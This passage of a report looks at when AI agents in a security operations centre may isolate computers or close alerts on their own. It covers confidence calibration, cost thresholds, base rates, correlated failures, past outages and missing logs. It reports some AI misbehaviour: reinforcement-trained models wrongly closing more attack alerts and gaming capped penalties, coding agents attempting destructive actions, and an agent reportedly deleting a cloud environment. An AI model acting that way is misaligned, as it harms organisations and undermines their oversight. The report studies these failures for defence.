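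The models seem to have benefited from the same assumption. The analysts isolated no computers in nine incidents, and each combination of model and instructions was marked down for eight or nine isolations. The checker therefore appears to have accepted a model's isolation wherever an analyst had also isolated a computer, and rejected it otherwise. This would also explain why the checker never removed an action the analysts had taken. Barbieri and colleagues present the absence of such removals as evidence that enforcing the rules did not make the plans less useful.

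The models proposed isolating a computer in about 94% of their plans for incidents where analysts had done so, and in 35 of 36 plans for the nine incidents where analysts had not. Nine incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that the models proposed isolation less often when analysts had held back.

The checker's main advantage is that it applies a rule the same way regardless of the model or its instructions. It can also keep an unapproved action in the plan and mark it for a person to decide, which suits a SOC better than deleting it. But it only checks whether approval exists, not whether isolating the computer is a good idea.

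### Does a confident verdict mean a correct one?

A SOC could let an agent act alone when it is very confident and require approval otherwise. This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Its confidence must also be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't indicate which of its verdicts are wrong.

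*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on security verdicts. Canale simulated the infrastructure of a large technology company and had models decide which alerts to close. An agent that closes an alert too readily also fails to hold back. Of 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21.

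Canale then let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was not too high. Flash-Lite still closed 17 of the 59. Judging by the study's counts, about a third of the alerts it closed under this rule were real attacks, whereas a calibrated model would have been wrong at most a tenth of the time. More than half of the simulation's alerts were real attacks. In most SOCs the share is smaller, so fewer of the confident closures would be wrong.

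Training can also make a model's confidence scores meaningless. Canale trained a small open model on examples that all gave a confidence of 0.9. The model then output 0.9 for every alert, so a rule based on its confidence would have had no effect.

Having a second agent challenge the verdict may work better. In the redesign by Tsegai and colleagues, the investigating agent was 95% confident that seven successful logins to one mailbox within three minutes were an attack, although the pattern also fitted an email program reconnecting. The challenging agent objected strongly, and the judge correctly dismissed the alert. Across all 1,247 alerts, the challenger objected strongly 31 times and the investigator was wrong every time, so a strong objection was a good reason to doubt a verdict. The lack of one did not mean the verdict was right, because the challenger raised at most a weak objection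 to the roughly 19 alerts that the system finally got wrong, including seven missed attacks.

Research outside security has found similar results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, perhaps because an agent that has chosen an action tends to justify it. The confidence scores still helped to rank answers by reliability.

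A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models on factual questions. When a correct answer from Gemma 4 31B was compared with an incorrect one, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The same ratings predicted very well whether the model would stand by its answer or decline to give one. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its answers ranked the correct answer higher 66% of the time. Canale suggests calculating confidence in a similar way for security verdicts, but has not tested it.

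### How sure is sure enough?

A calibrated agent would still need to know how sure it has to be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the answer from two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, W the cost of a wrong action and L the cost of asking a person. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average and asking costs L, so the agent should act only if

p > 1 − L/W

If wrongly isolating the laptop is four times as bad as asking an analyst, the agent should be at least 75% sure before acting. If a wrong action against the payment server is 50 times as bad as asking, it should be at least 98% sure. The formula assumes the analyst answers correctly, and L has to include any damage the attacker does while the agent waits.

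DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and let it act or ask a person. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask at a stated accuracy of about 53%, while the related GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to ask than act at almost any stated accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold, so a SOC that switches models could unintentionally change how often its agent acts without asking.

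Instructions helped some models. When researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, the share of its decisions that fit this weighting rose from 65% to 76%. When the model also reasoned more, the share reached 87%. Qwen3.5 9B barely improved with either change alone but rose from 62% to 79% with both. These results are one reason to suspect that OpenSec's models might have done better with more room to reason.

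### Can training improve restraint?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got much better results by training Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of asking. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including on a type of task missing from its training. But it had learned to do the calculation, not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the stated accuracy, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. A SOC could supply a reliable figure only for kinds of alerts whose outcomes it has already recorded.

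Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it worked examples, has been less successful in security. Barnes used OpenSec's scores to train Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The trained model made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and contained only 47.5% of the correct targets. Barnes compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not with Qwen3 4B before the training, so the experiment can't show whether training helped or hurt. Barnes thinks the scoring was at least partly to blame, because a model can raise its score by acting more often when the penalty for wrong actions is capped. Barnes proposes rewarding agents for checking the evidence about a target before they contain it.

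Canale compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A version trained on labelled examples wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types it had not seen in training. The rate rose in all six separate reinforcement learning runs, to between 43% and 86%. Another round of training on labelled examples lowered it to 13%.

The training reward may explain the rise. A model gained one point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. That threshold is far too high when closing an alert can hide an attack. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results, partly because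 this training method compares answers with one another and can cancel out the larger penalty.

Reinforcement learning appeared to help when the test contained only types of attack that the model had seen in training, cutting wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. A SOC that tested its agent only on familiar attacks could therefore miss the harm and conclude that the agent had become more careful.

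AI companies also train for restraint outside security. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had changed files during the work. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The method might suit containment, where an agent has to avoid disrupting other people's legitimate work. However, a coding agent can often see whose changes it would destroy, while an agent about to isolate a server may not be able to see whose work it would disrupt.

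The alternative is to use a check outside the model to control when it may act. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a filter for systems that label alerts by attack technique. The filter sets a threshold using alerts whose techniques are already known, then uses it to list every plausible technique for a new alert. If the list contains only one technique, the system labels the alert automatically. Otherwise, an analyst decides. The threshold is reliable only while new alerts resemble those used to set it. Labeling alerts is also much safer to automate than isolating a computer.

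Canale's complete system also has rules that limit which alerts the model can close. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model may close others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 attacks that the system detected reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but at least one alert stayed open for each of the other 25 attacks. In three new simulations, the model's verdict determined whether analysts would see 23 of the attacks, and it closed every alert for four of them.

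## Why can a small error rate make automatic containment too costly?

An agent that mislabels only 1 in 100 harmless alerts as attacks can still be wrong most times it reports an attack, because a SOC receives far more harmless alerts than real ones. The harm from these mistakes depends on what the agent does after each verdict. An error rate that is tolerable for laptops can be disastrous for a payment server, and a mistake repeated across thousands of machines can halt a whole company's operations.

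### Why most "attack" verdicts can be wrong

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, 2 of which come from real attacks. The base rate, or share of alerts that are real attacks, is 0.2%. The SOC's agent catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. On an average day it correctly reports 1.9 attacks (95% of 2) and wrongly reports about 10 (1% of 998). Only 1.9 of its 11.9 "attack" verdicts are correct, a precision of 16%. If it isolated a laptop after every such verdict, it would cut off about ten employees a day by mistake to contain about two attacks.

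The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of attacks the agent catches and f is the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags as attacks. When b is very small, f affects precision far more than t. Catching every attack would raise the agent's precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving f would raise it to 28%. To reach 90%, the agent could wrongly flag only about 1 in 4,700 harmless alerts, or roughly one every five days.

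Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten records. If ten records make one event, 2 events in 100,000 are intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm for only 1 harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. In the published test results Axelsson examined, several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for such a site.

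An agent usually has an easier job than Axelsson's detector, because it reads alerts that other software has already selected from the raw records. How much easier depends on the share of those alerts that are real.

### How rare real attacks are

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre's SOC received these alerts between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 1 in 10,000 were linked to a successful attack. At that base rate, fewer than 1% of the "attack" verdicts from the agent in the example would be correct.

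The figure is so low partly because it counts only successful attacks. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and blocking the address behind a failed attack would hardly be a mistake. The share of alerts that justify action is therefore much higher for blocking an outside address than for isolating a computer. The centre already treats the two actions differently. Since 2020, a router has automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts.

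Alerts also come in clusters. When an intruder took over one of the centre's database servers in 2021, the attack set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly all of the same type, and an agent would have needed to recognise only one of them. Yang and colleagues warn that one SOC cannot represent all the others. The research centre keeps parts of its network open to outsiders, which makes attacks harder to tell from legitimate connections.

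*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that found much lower false positive rates, between 20% and 32%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a false positive. In the Illinois data, 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, meaning that a detection rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation. Many analysts don't call these false positives. The label makes no difference for automatic containment, because isolating a laptop over a benign trigger still interrupts legitimate work.

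The base rate also varies by type of alert. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 5.8% of them were genuine security risks, though a risk is not necessarily an attack. The table shows how these differences would affect an agent that catches 95% of attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless alerts for attacks, regardless of alert type.

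| Share of alerts that are real | Precision | Harmless alerts it could condemn and still reach 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (a recent benchmark) | 99% | 1 in 6 |
| 5.8% (alerts related to AI) | 85% | 1 in 150 |
| 0.2% (the example) | 16% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 0.01% (the Illinois SOC) | 0.9% | 1 in 95,000 |

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark in the first row, tested an investigation agent that Amazon Web Services had built. The test included 475 attacks replayed in real cloud environments and 319 harmless cases that resembled attacks. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks but wrongly labeled 85 of the harmless cases, or 26.6%, as attacks. Because the test contained so many attacks, 84% of the agent's "attack" verdicts were still correct. If only 2 of 1,000 daily alerts were real, the same error rates would produce about 266 wrong verdicts a day, and only 0.7%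 of the agent's "attack" verdicts would be correct.

That calculation is probably too harsh, since the researchers chose harmless cases that looked suspicious, and many everyday alerts are easier to dismiss. But the benchmark's results for each type of attack add up to about 100 harmless cases wrongly judged malicious, not 85, so the agent may have done slightly worse than reported.

Human analysts have the same problem. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts working under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of attacks and mistake 20% to 30% of harmless alerts for attacks. But an analyst can review only a limited number of alerts a day, while an agent connected to EDR software could isolate all 266 computers.

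The benchmark's scoring also gives detection nine times the weight of avoiding false alarms, partly because "a false alarm wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". That weighting is reasonable for an agent that only advises, but if the agent can isolate computers, a false alarm can also disrupt the work that depends on them.

High precision is possible even with a low base rate. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined many weak alerts into a single judgement at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and found all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. Combining evidence can work this well because independent checks rarely make the same mistake. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless alerts, both will flag the same one only once in 10,000 times. If each also catches 95% of attacks, both will catch about 90% of them, and an agent that acts only when both flag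 an alert will have a precision of about 95% in the example SOC. But these figures hold only if the checks are independent, and a harmless but unusual login from a holiday resort could trigger both.

It is also hard to prove that an agent's error rate is low enough. GPT-5 misjudged none of the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, the triage test described earlier, but at 95% confidence its true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 4,700, an agent would have to judge about 14,000 harmless alerts without a mistake. The example SOC receives that many in two weeks, but someone would have to establish the right answer for each one.

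### When acting at once is worth it

An agent does not always need high precision, because some wrong actions do very little harm. Suppose it has finished investigating and estimates that the probability of a real attack is p. It can contain the suspected attack immediately or wait for a person to review the case. Let D be the loss from mistakenly interrupting legitimate work, and L the extra loss if a real attack continues during the review.

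- It can act at once. If the alert is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p, the organisation loses D. The average cost is (1 − p)D.
- It can wait for review. If the attack is real, the organisation loses L. The average cost is pL.

When the attack is real, containment interrupts the user's work under either option, because the reviewer would order it too. That cost therefore cancels out. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)D is less than pL, which rearranges to

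p > D / (D + L)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived a rule for acting or escalating that has the same logic, but their L was a fixed amount representing the whole loss from asking a person. Here, waiting does harm only when the attack is real.

The table applies the formula to the laptop and the payment server, using invented costs. The last row combines the formula with the base rate, assuming that 2 alerts in 1,000 are real and that the agent catches 95% of them. It shows the largest share of harmless alerts that the agent could mistake for attacks before automatic containment became more expensive than waiting.

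| | Isolate the laptop | Shut down the payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong interruption (D) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Act at once if the probability of attack exceeds | 1% | 71% |
| Harmless alerts the agent could condemn | 19% | 1 in 1,300 |

If the agent's "attack" verdicts are right 16% of the time, it should therefore isolate a laptop immediately but ask for approval before isolating a payment server. If all 12 of a day's verdicts concerned laptops, isolating them immediately would cost about $2,000 in lost work, while waiting would cost about $38,000 in extra damage from the two real attacks. If all 12 concerned payment servers, acting immediately would cost about $5 million and waiting about $380,000.

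Some agents would fail to meet even a 1% threshold. With the error rates from the Amazon benchmark and 2 real alerts in 1,000, precision was 0.7%, too low to justify isolating even a laptop on the agent's verdict alone. The example agent would also fall just short of the threshold at the Illinois SOC's base rate.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Reviewer mistakes lower the threshold because they reduce the benefit of waiting. If a reviewer wrongly approved a quarter of harmless shutdowns, waiting would no longer prevent every needless outage, and the server's threshold would fall from 71% to 65%. If the reviewer also dismissed some real attacks, the threshold would fall further.

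The costs are also uncertain. L counts only the damage that the action would prevent, and depends mainly on how fast the attacker moves. D depends on how quickly someone notices and reverses the mistake, and can grow when mistakes are frequent. An organisation might accept wrongly isolating one laptop a week at a cost of $200, but ten a day could lead employees to ask for exemptions or stop using their company laptops for urgent work.

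The agent also needs a trustworthy value for p. Its own stated confidence is a poor source, as the tests of confidence showed, so the SOC would need to use the outcomes of similar past alerts, and often there are none. In a sample of 596 alerts from one SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) examined, more than half were first-time occurrences. An approximate value may be enough for the laptop, because an agent that is sure the probability is between 5% and 50% should isolate it anyway. But an agent with the same uncertainty should not shut down the server.

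Instead of acting at once or waiting for a person, an agent could delay its response or take a milder step. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes detection useless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. A milder step could be to cancel the account's current sign-ins while continuing to investigate. If this cost $5 in lost time and prevented half of the $20,000 loss, it would be worth doing at any probability of compromise above 0.05%.

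### Why repeated errors are worse than independent ones

These calculations treat each mistake as a separate event. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly isolated on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 10 laptops go offline each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the errors have a common cause, no laptops go offline on most days, but on one day in 1,000 all 10,000 go offline together.

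Both cases average ten wrongful isolations a day, which would cost $2,000 at $200 each. But the $200 figure assumes that someone can release the laptop quickly. If each release takes a technician 15 minutes, one technician can release ten laptops in two and a half hours, but 10,000 would keep ten technicians busy for more than six weeks. Employees could not borrow a colleague's computer in the meantime, and the technicians' own laptops might be offline too. If the cost per laptop rose to $10,000 as a result, the threshold for isolating it would rise from 1% to 33%.

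Every copy of an agent uses the same model and instructions, so whatever misleads it about one laptop will probably mislead it about the next. Human analysts differ more in their habits and experience. Many laptops also behave alike. If a company installs a new program on all of them overnight and it resembles malware, the agent may receive thousands of nearly identical alerts and judge them all the same way.

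A single fault may also cause many false alerts. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that Microsoft's security software flagged links to Google Search as malicious. An agent that isolated every computer on which someone had opened a flagged link could have disconnected nearly every computer in an office within minutes.

A company can't solve the problem by forbidding mass isolation, because fast-spreading ransomware can also produce the same alert on thousands of machines. L is also enormous in that case.

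### What past outages show about the cost

The McAfee failure of 2010 is an old but close precedent, because the software itself classified a file as malicious and contained it. On 21 April, McAfee sent its antivirus customers an update meant to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as the virus. Microsoft (2010) warned that once McAfee's software quarantined the file, the computer would restart repeatedly.

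Early estimates of the number of affected computers started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. On DShield's reader reports page, *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, one administrator wrote that the update had disabled the computers of almost all 600 users in a head office and call centres. McAfee said computers with a certain scanning option switched off were safe, eWeek reported. Since companies usually configure their computers alike, this option may help explain why the update disabled nearly all the computers at some companies and none at others.

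McAfee first said the update had passed its quality tests, and later blamed a change in its testing environment. It withdrew the update and released a corrected one, but many of the damaged computers could not download it. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* lists lost network connections and unusable USB ports among the symptoms, so the false positive had disabled two obvious ways to deliver the repair. The administrator with 600 users had to visit each machine. Recovery time therefore depended on how many computers a company lost and how many people it could send to fix them.

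The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was much larger, although it did not result from a containment decision. CrowdStrike sells EDR software that runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. On 19 July it sent out a faulty configuration file that made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed a person to start them in recovery mode and delete it. About 99% of the affected software was back online after about ten days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and lawsuits followed.

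The outage shows how much damage a single error can do through privileged security software that reaches every machine at once. An agent that isolates computers sends its commands through the same kind of software. The outage is not evidence of how often agents misjudge alerts, because no software had judged the affected computers to be compromised.

In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, which many organisations use to manage employee accounts, wrongly reported that passwords had leaked and locked the accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) quotes Microsoft as explaining that it discovered on 18 April that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally set off the leak alerts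 that led to the lockouts.

According to the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft said that a small percentage of users received the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a number. The timing is also in doubt, because Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes a lockout on the morning of Saturday 19 April. The article reports finding nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service status page. Administrators had to work out for themselves that the alerts were false and then unlock the accounts, so recovery time varied between organisations.

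An AI agent might well have made this worse. It would have received warnings of leaked credentials for many accounts at once from Microsoft's own identity service, whose warnings are normally good evidence. Some administrators suspected an error, partly because the supposedly leaked credentials should not have been vulnerable to ordinary password breaches. An agent could make the same check, but only if it assessed whether the alert itself was plausible.

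Reversing a wrong action quickly doesn't always end the outage it caused. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, went down on 19 May 2026 when Google Cloud mistakenly suspended its account. TechRadar reported that the suspension was part of an automated sweep that also hit other customers. There is no indication that an AI agent made the decision. According to a timeline by webhosting.today (2026), Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored the account 19 minutes later. Railway did not recover its computing and network services until 01:30 the next morning, and it closed the incident at 07:58.

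The damage also spread beyond Google's cloud. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain that some network routes depended on the suspended systems. When the stored copies of those routes expired, applications running elsewhere became unreachable too. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers could not retrieve their database backups during the outage because the tools for doing so were also offline. An estimate of D based on the 19 minutes before Google restored the account would have been too low by a factor of about 30 on duration alone.

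As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a major outage that an AI agent caused by containing the wrong machine, but organisations have little reason to publicise such mistakes. Agents with other jobs have reportedly caused outages. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, March 2026) describes failures on Amazon's shopping site that the company's internal documents linked to inaccurate advice an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. A containment agent that relied on an outdated list of critical servers could make a similar mistake.

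A series of outages in November 2026 was less directly connected to AI. AI models had found so many software flaws that companies were rushing to install the fixes. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner linked botched fixes to failures at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. People were still approving and installing these fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". An analyst who approves an agent's request to isolate a server without knowing what depends on it could cause the same kind of outage.

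## What can an agent not see?

An agent can interpret every record correctly and still isolate the wrong computer because an important record is missing. Even with complete telemetry, it may have no record that the server it is about to isolate runs the payroll. When an agent finds no sign of an attack, the machine may be healthy, or the agent may not be getting enough data from it.

### How telemetry comes to be incomplete

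The simplest gap is a computer without EDR software. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that 16 of 23 federal agencies reported EDR on at least 80% of their devices. An agency could meet that 80% target with one in five devices unmonitored. CISA has since finished its work to support the agencies' EDR deployment, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM chief cites major progress in EDR deployment*, but that doesn't mean every device now has it.

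Coverage figures also depend on an accurate list of devices, because a computer left off the list is left out of the total too. Officials from seven agencies told GAO that they corrected errors by hand because of data quality problems in CISA's monitoring programme.

Other gaps arise because nobody collected the logs or kept them long enough. GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline to meet federal logging requirements, and that the Department of Commerce still hadn't shown by May 2026 that it met them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that the volume of data had by then become expensive to maintain. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the requirements that month. Under its *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), agencies report what percentage of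 their systems reach each level of proficiency in areas such as inventory, log collection and retention.

Large companies with mature logging have gaps in their logs too. In the SOC of a major internet company, *SherAgent* found missing logs in 11.4% of cases. Reading and writing files produces so many records that software merges or discards some, occasionally including ones an investigator needs. Logs are hard to collect from virtual and external devices, and old records expire. One web browser sent all its traffic through a single address, so the logs showed that address instead of the sites people had visited.

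Attackers cause some of the gaps by deleting logs. They can also act without setting off alerts, as the attackers in SecRespond did for most of their actions. A separate problem is that attackers can forge log entries.

Some systems don't log every event that their documentation says they do. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not generate the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. An agent that relied on this documentation would take a missing entry as proof that nobody had changed the setting.

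### The email theft of 2023

An organisation usually cannot see inside its suppliers' systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US government's official account, describes how in May and June 2023 a group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud email. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to China. Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. The group had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business accounts too. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

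The State Department discovered the theft because it had bought a more expensive licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox. The department had written its own detection rule for that log. According to CISA and FBI guidance, the suspicious entries contained unexpected application identifiers. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been mistaken for normal use. Staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a day after the first anomalies.

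Customers without the premium licence could not see this log. An agent working for one of them could have searched every record it had and found nothing wrong.

Even Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices. An agent acting on that assumption would have reset passwords and isolated laptops, which would not have stopped someone who could forge tokens. Only Microsoft could cancel the key or identify most of the victims.

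Microsoft's own records had gaps as well. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before the published date of 15 May. It also had no logs showing how the group obtained the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses and were still investigating them nine months later.

After the theft drew criticism, Microsoft opened the logs to all agencies that used its auditing product, whatever their licence, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. It also raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days, the article reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Microsoft had charged extra for detailed logs until recently, and recommended that all cloud providers stop charging extra for them. According to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company also began keeping audit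 logs for its identity systems for two years.

### Microsoft's lost logs

Microsoft was losing its customers' logs in the month of that progress report. On 2 September 2024, a fix to its log collection service triggered a bug in the software that uploads log data. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Engineers took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround of repeatedly restarting the software, according to Help Net Security. The restarts delayed some of the logs that did arrive, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*.

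Cybersecurity Dive describes the result as a partial loss of more than two weeks of security logs. Microsoft could not recover some of the data. The affected records included sign-ins to Microsoft's identity service (Entra) and alerts in its SIEM (Sentinel).

The services themselves kept running, so customers had little reason to suspect a problem. If the late-night login to the employee's laptop had happened in those weeks, an agent might have searched for earlier sign-ins from the same foreign address and found none. The agent could not have told from the empty result whether the records were missing or the sign-ins had never happened.

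Security providers lose data too. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a failure in January 2026 that kept some Microsoft 365 telemetry from reaching the company's monitoring service for more than two days, although Microsoft's built-in alerts still worked. An agent can allow for such failures only if something checks that each source is still delivering records at its usual rate.

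### How much of an attack the records can prove

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what each kind of gap hides in *APTInvestBench*. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports, generated 16.4 million log records of attacks and ordinary activity, and removed some of the records. The table covers the ten attacks used for the main tests and shows how many of the attackers' actions could be proved from the remaining records.

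| Records available | Attack actions that the records could prove |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| A sample that keeps or drops related records together | 94.7% |
| Records from computers only | 85.3% |
| All except the evidence for one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Recent records only, with a different limit for each source | 65.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

For about a quarter of the actions, either computer records or network records were enough as proof. Another 60% needed computer records, and 12% needed network records. A missing EDR sensor therefore hides far more actions than a missing network log. Almost a third of the actions were hidden because records weren't kept long enough. The figure for erased evidence depends on how many actions the researchers chose to hide, so it doesn't measure how well real attackers hide theirs.

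Agents also missed much of what the records could prove. Across all conditions, 11 models retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the provable actions. GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3% with complete telemetry, so this shortfall is likely to shrink somewhat as models improve.

Removing the network records changed which actions the agents proved more than it changed their scores. Among actions provable with or without those records, the share that the agents' reports backed with sufficient evidence fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But more than a third of the actions the agents had proved with complete logs lacked sufficient evidence without the network records, and newly proved actions made up most of the difference. In one case, an agent had a list of the available logs but queried a web log that wasn't on it. It never retrieved the records showing which program had created one of the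 attacker's files, although they were still available and it had found them when it had all the logs. A SOC therefore can't assume that an agent tested on complete logs will find the same compromised machines using the SOC's own logs, which may be incomplete.

### What the logs don't explain

Suppose complete telemetry shows an administrator's account copying the payment database to a new server at three in the morning. This could be theft or a planned migration. A migration might be recorded only in a maintenance calendar that the agent can't open.

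It also matters who owns an account or system. The first State Department accounts known to be compromised in 2023 included those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. A mailbox log doesn't record that the staff were working on the trip, but knowing this makes espionage a more plausible explanation. An agent that knows who owns a system also knows whom to ask about it.

Dependencies between systems are hard for an agent to find. Network logs show which machines have communicated recently, but a server that has sent no traffic for three weeks may run the payroll at the end of the month. Software can infer some dependencies from past traffic, but not how much a day's delay in payroll would cost the company.

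These gaps affect different parts of the earlier rule for when to act at once. Missing telemetry and unknown schedules make the probability of an attack less certain, while unknown dependencies make the harm from a mistaken interruption less certain. Better detection would not reveal what depends on the payment server.

### What silence is worth

The standard mathematical model for acting without full information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The true situation, such as which computers an attacker controls, is a hidden state. The agent takes an action, which may change the state, and then receives an observation, such as an alert or an empty search result. Because it can't see the state, it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every step:

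new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, a is the action and o is the observation. The sum over all current states gives the predicted probability of each new state s′ after the action. The agent then multiplies each prediction by the chance of seeing o in that state and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

If each of 100 computers has a 20% chance of being compromised, then on average 20 are compromised. Each computer's sensor detects a compromise 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so the sensors expose 12 of the 20 and miss 8. Those 8 and the 80 healthy computers raise no alert. A computer with a silent sensor therefore has an 8 in 88 chance of being compromised, or about 9%. This is less than half the original 20%, but an agent that records the computer as clean has made a mistake.

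The risk that at least one computer is compromised grows with the number of silent computers. If ten computers are silent and independent of one another, the chance that all ten are healthy is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 61%.

| Chance that the sensor reveals a compromise | Risk for one silent computer | Risk that at least one of ten is compromised |
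|---|---|---|
| 0% (no sensor) | 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 9% | 61% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 12% |

Real computers are rarely compromised independently. If one stolen password opens all ten, the attacker probably controls all or none of them. Ten silent sensors would then be strong evidence that the computers are healthy, provided the sensors fail independently. But an attacker who knows how to evade one sensor can probably evade ten identical ones. The other nine then add almost no evidence, and the risk stays near 9%. Searching the same incomplete log again also adds no evidence.

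### A response agent built on this model

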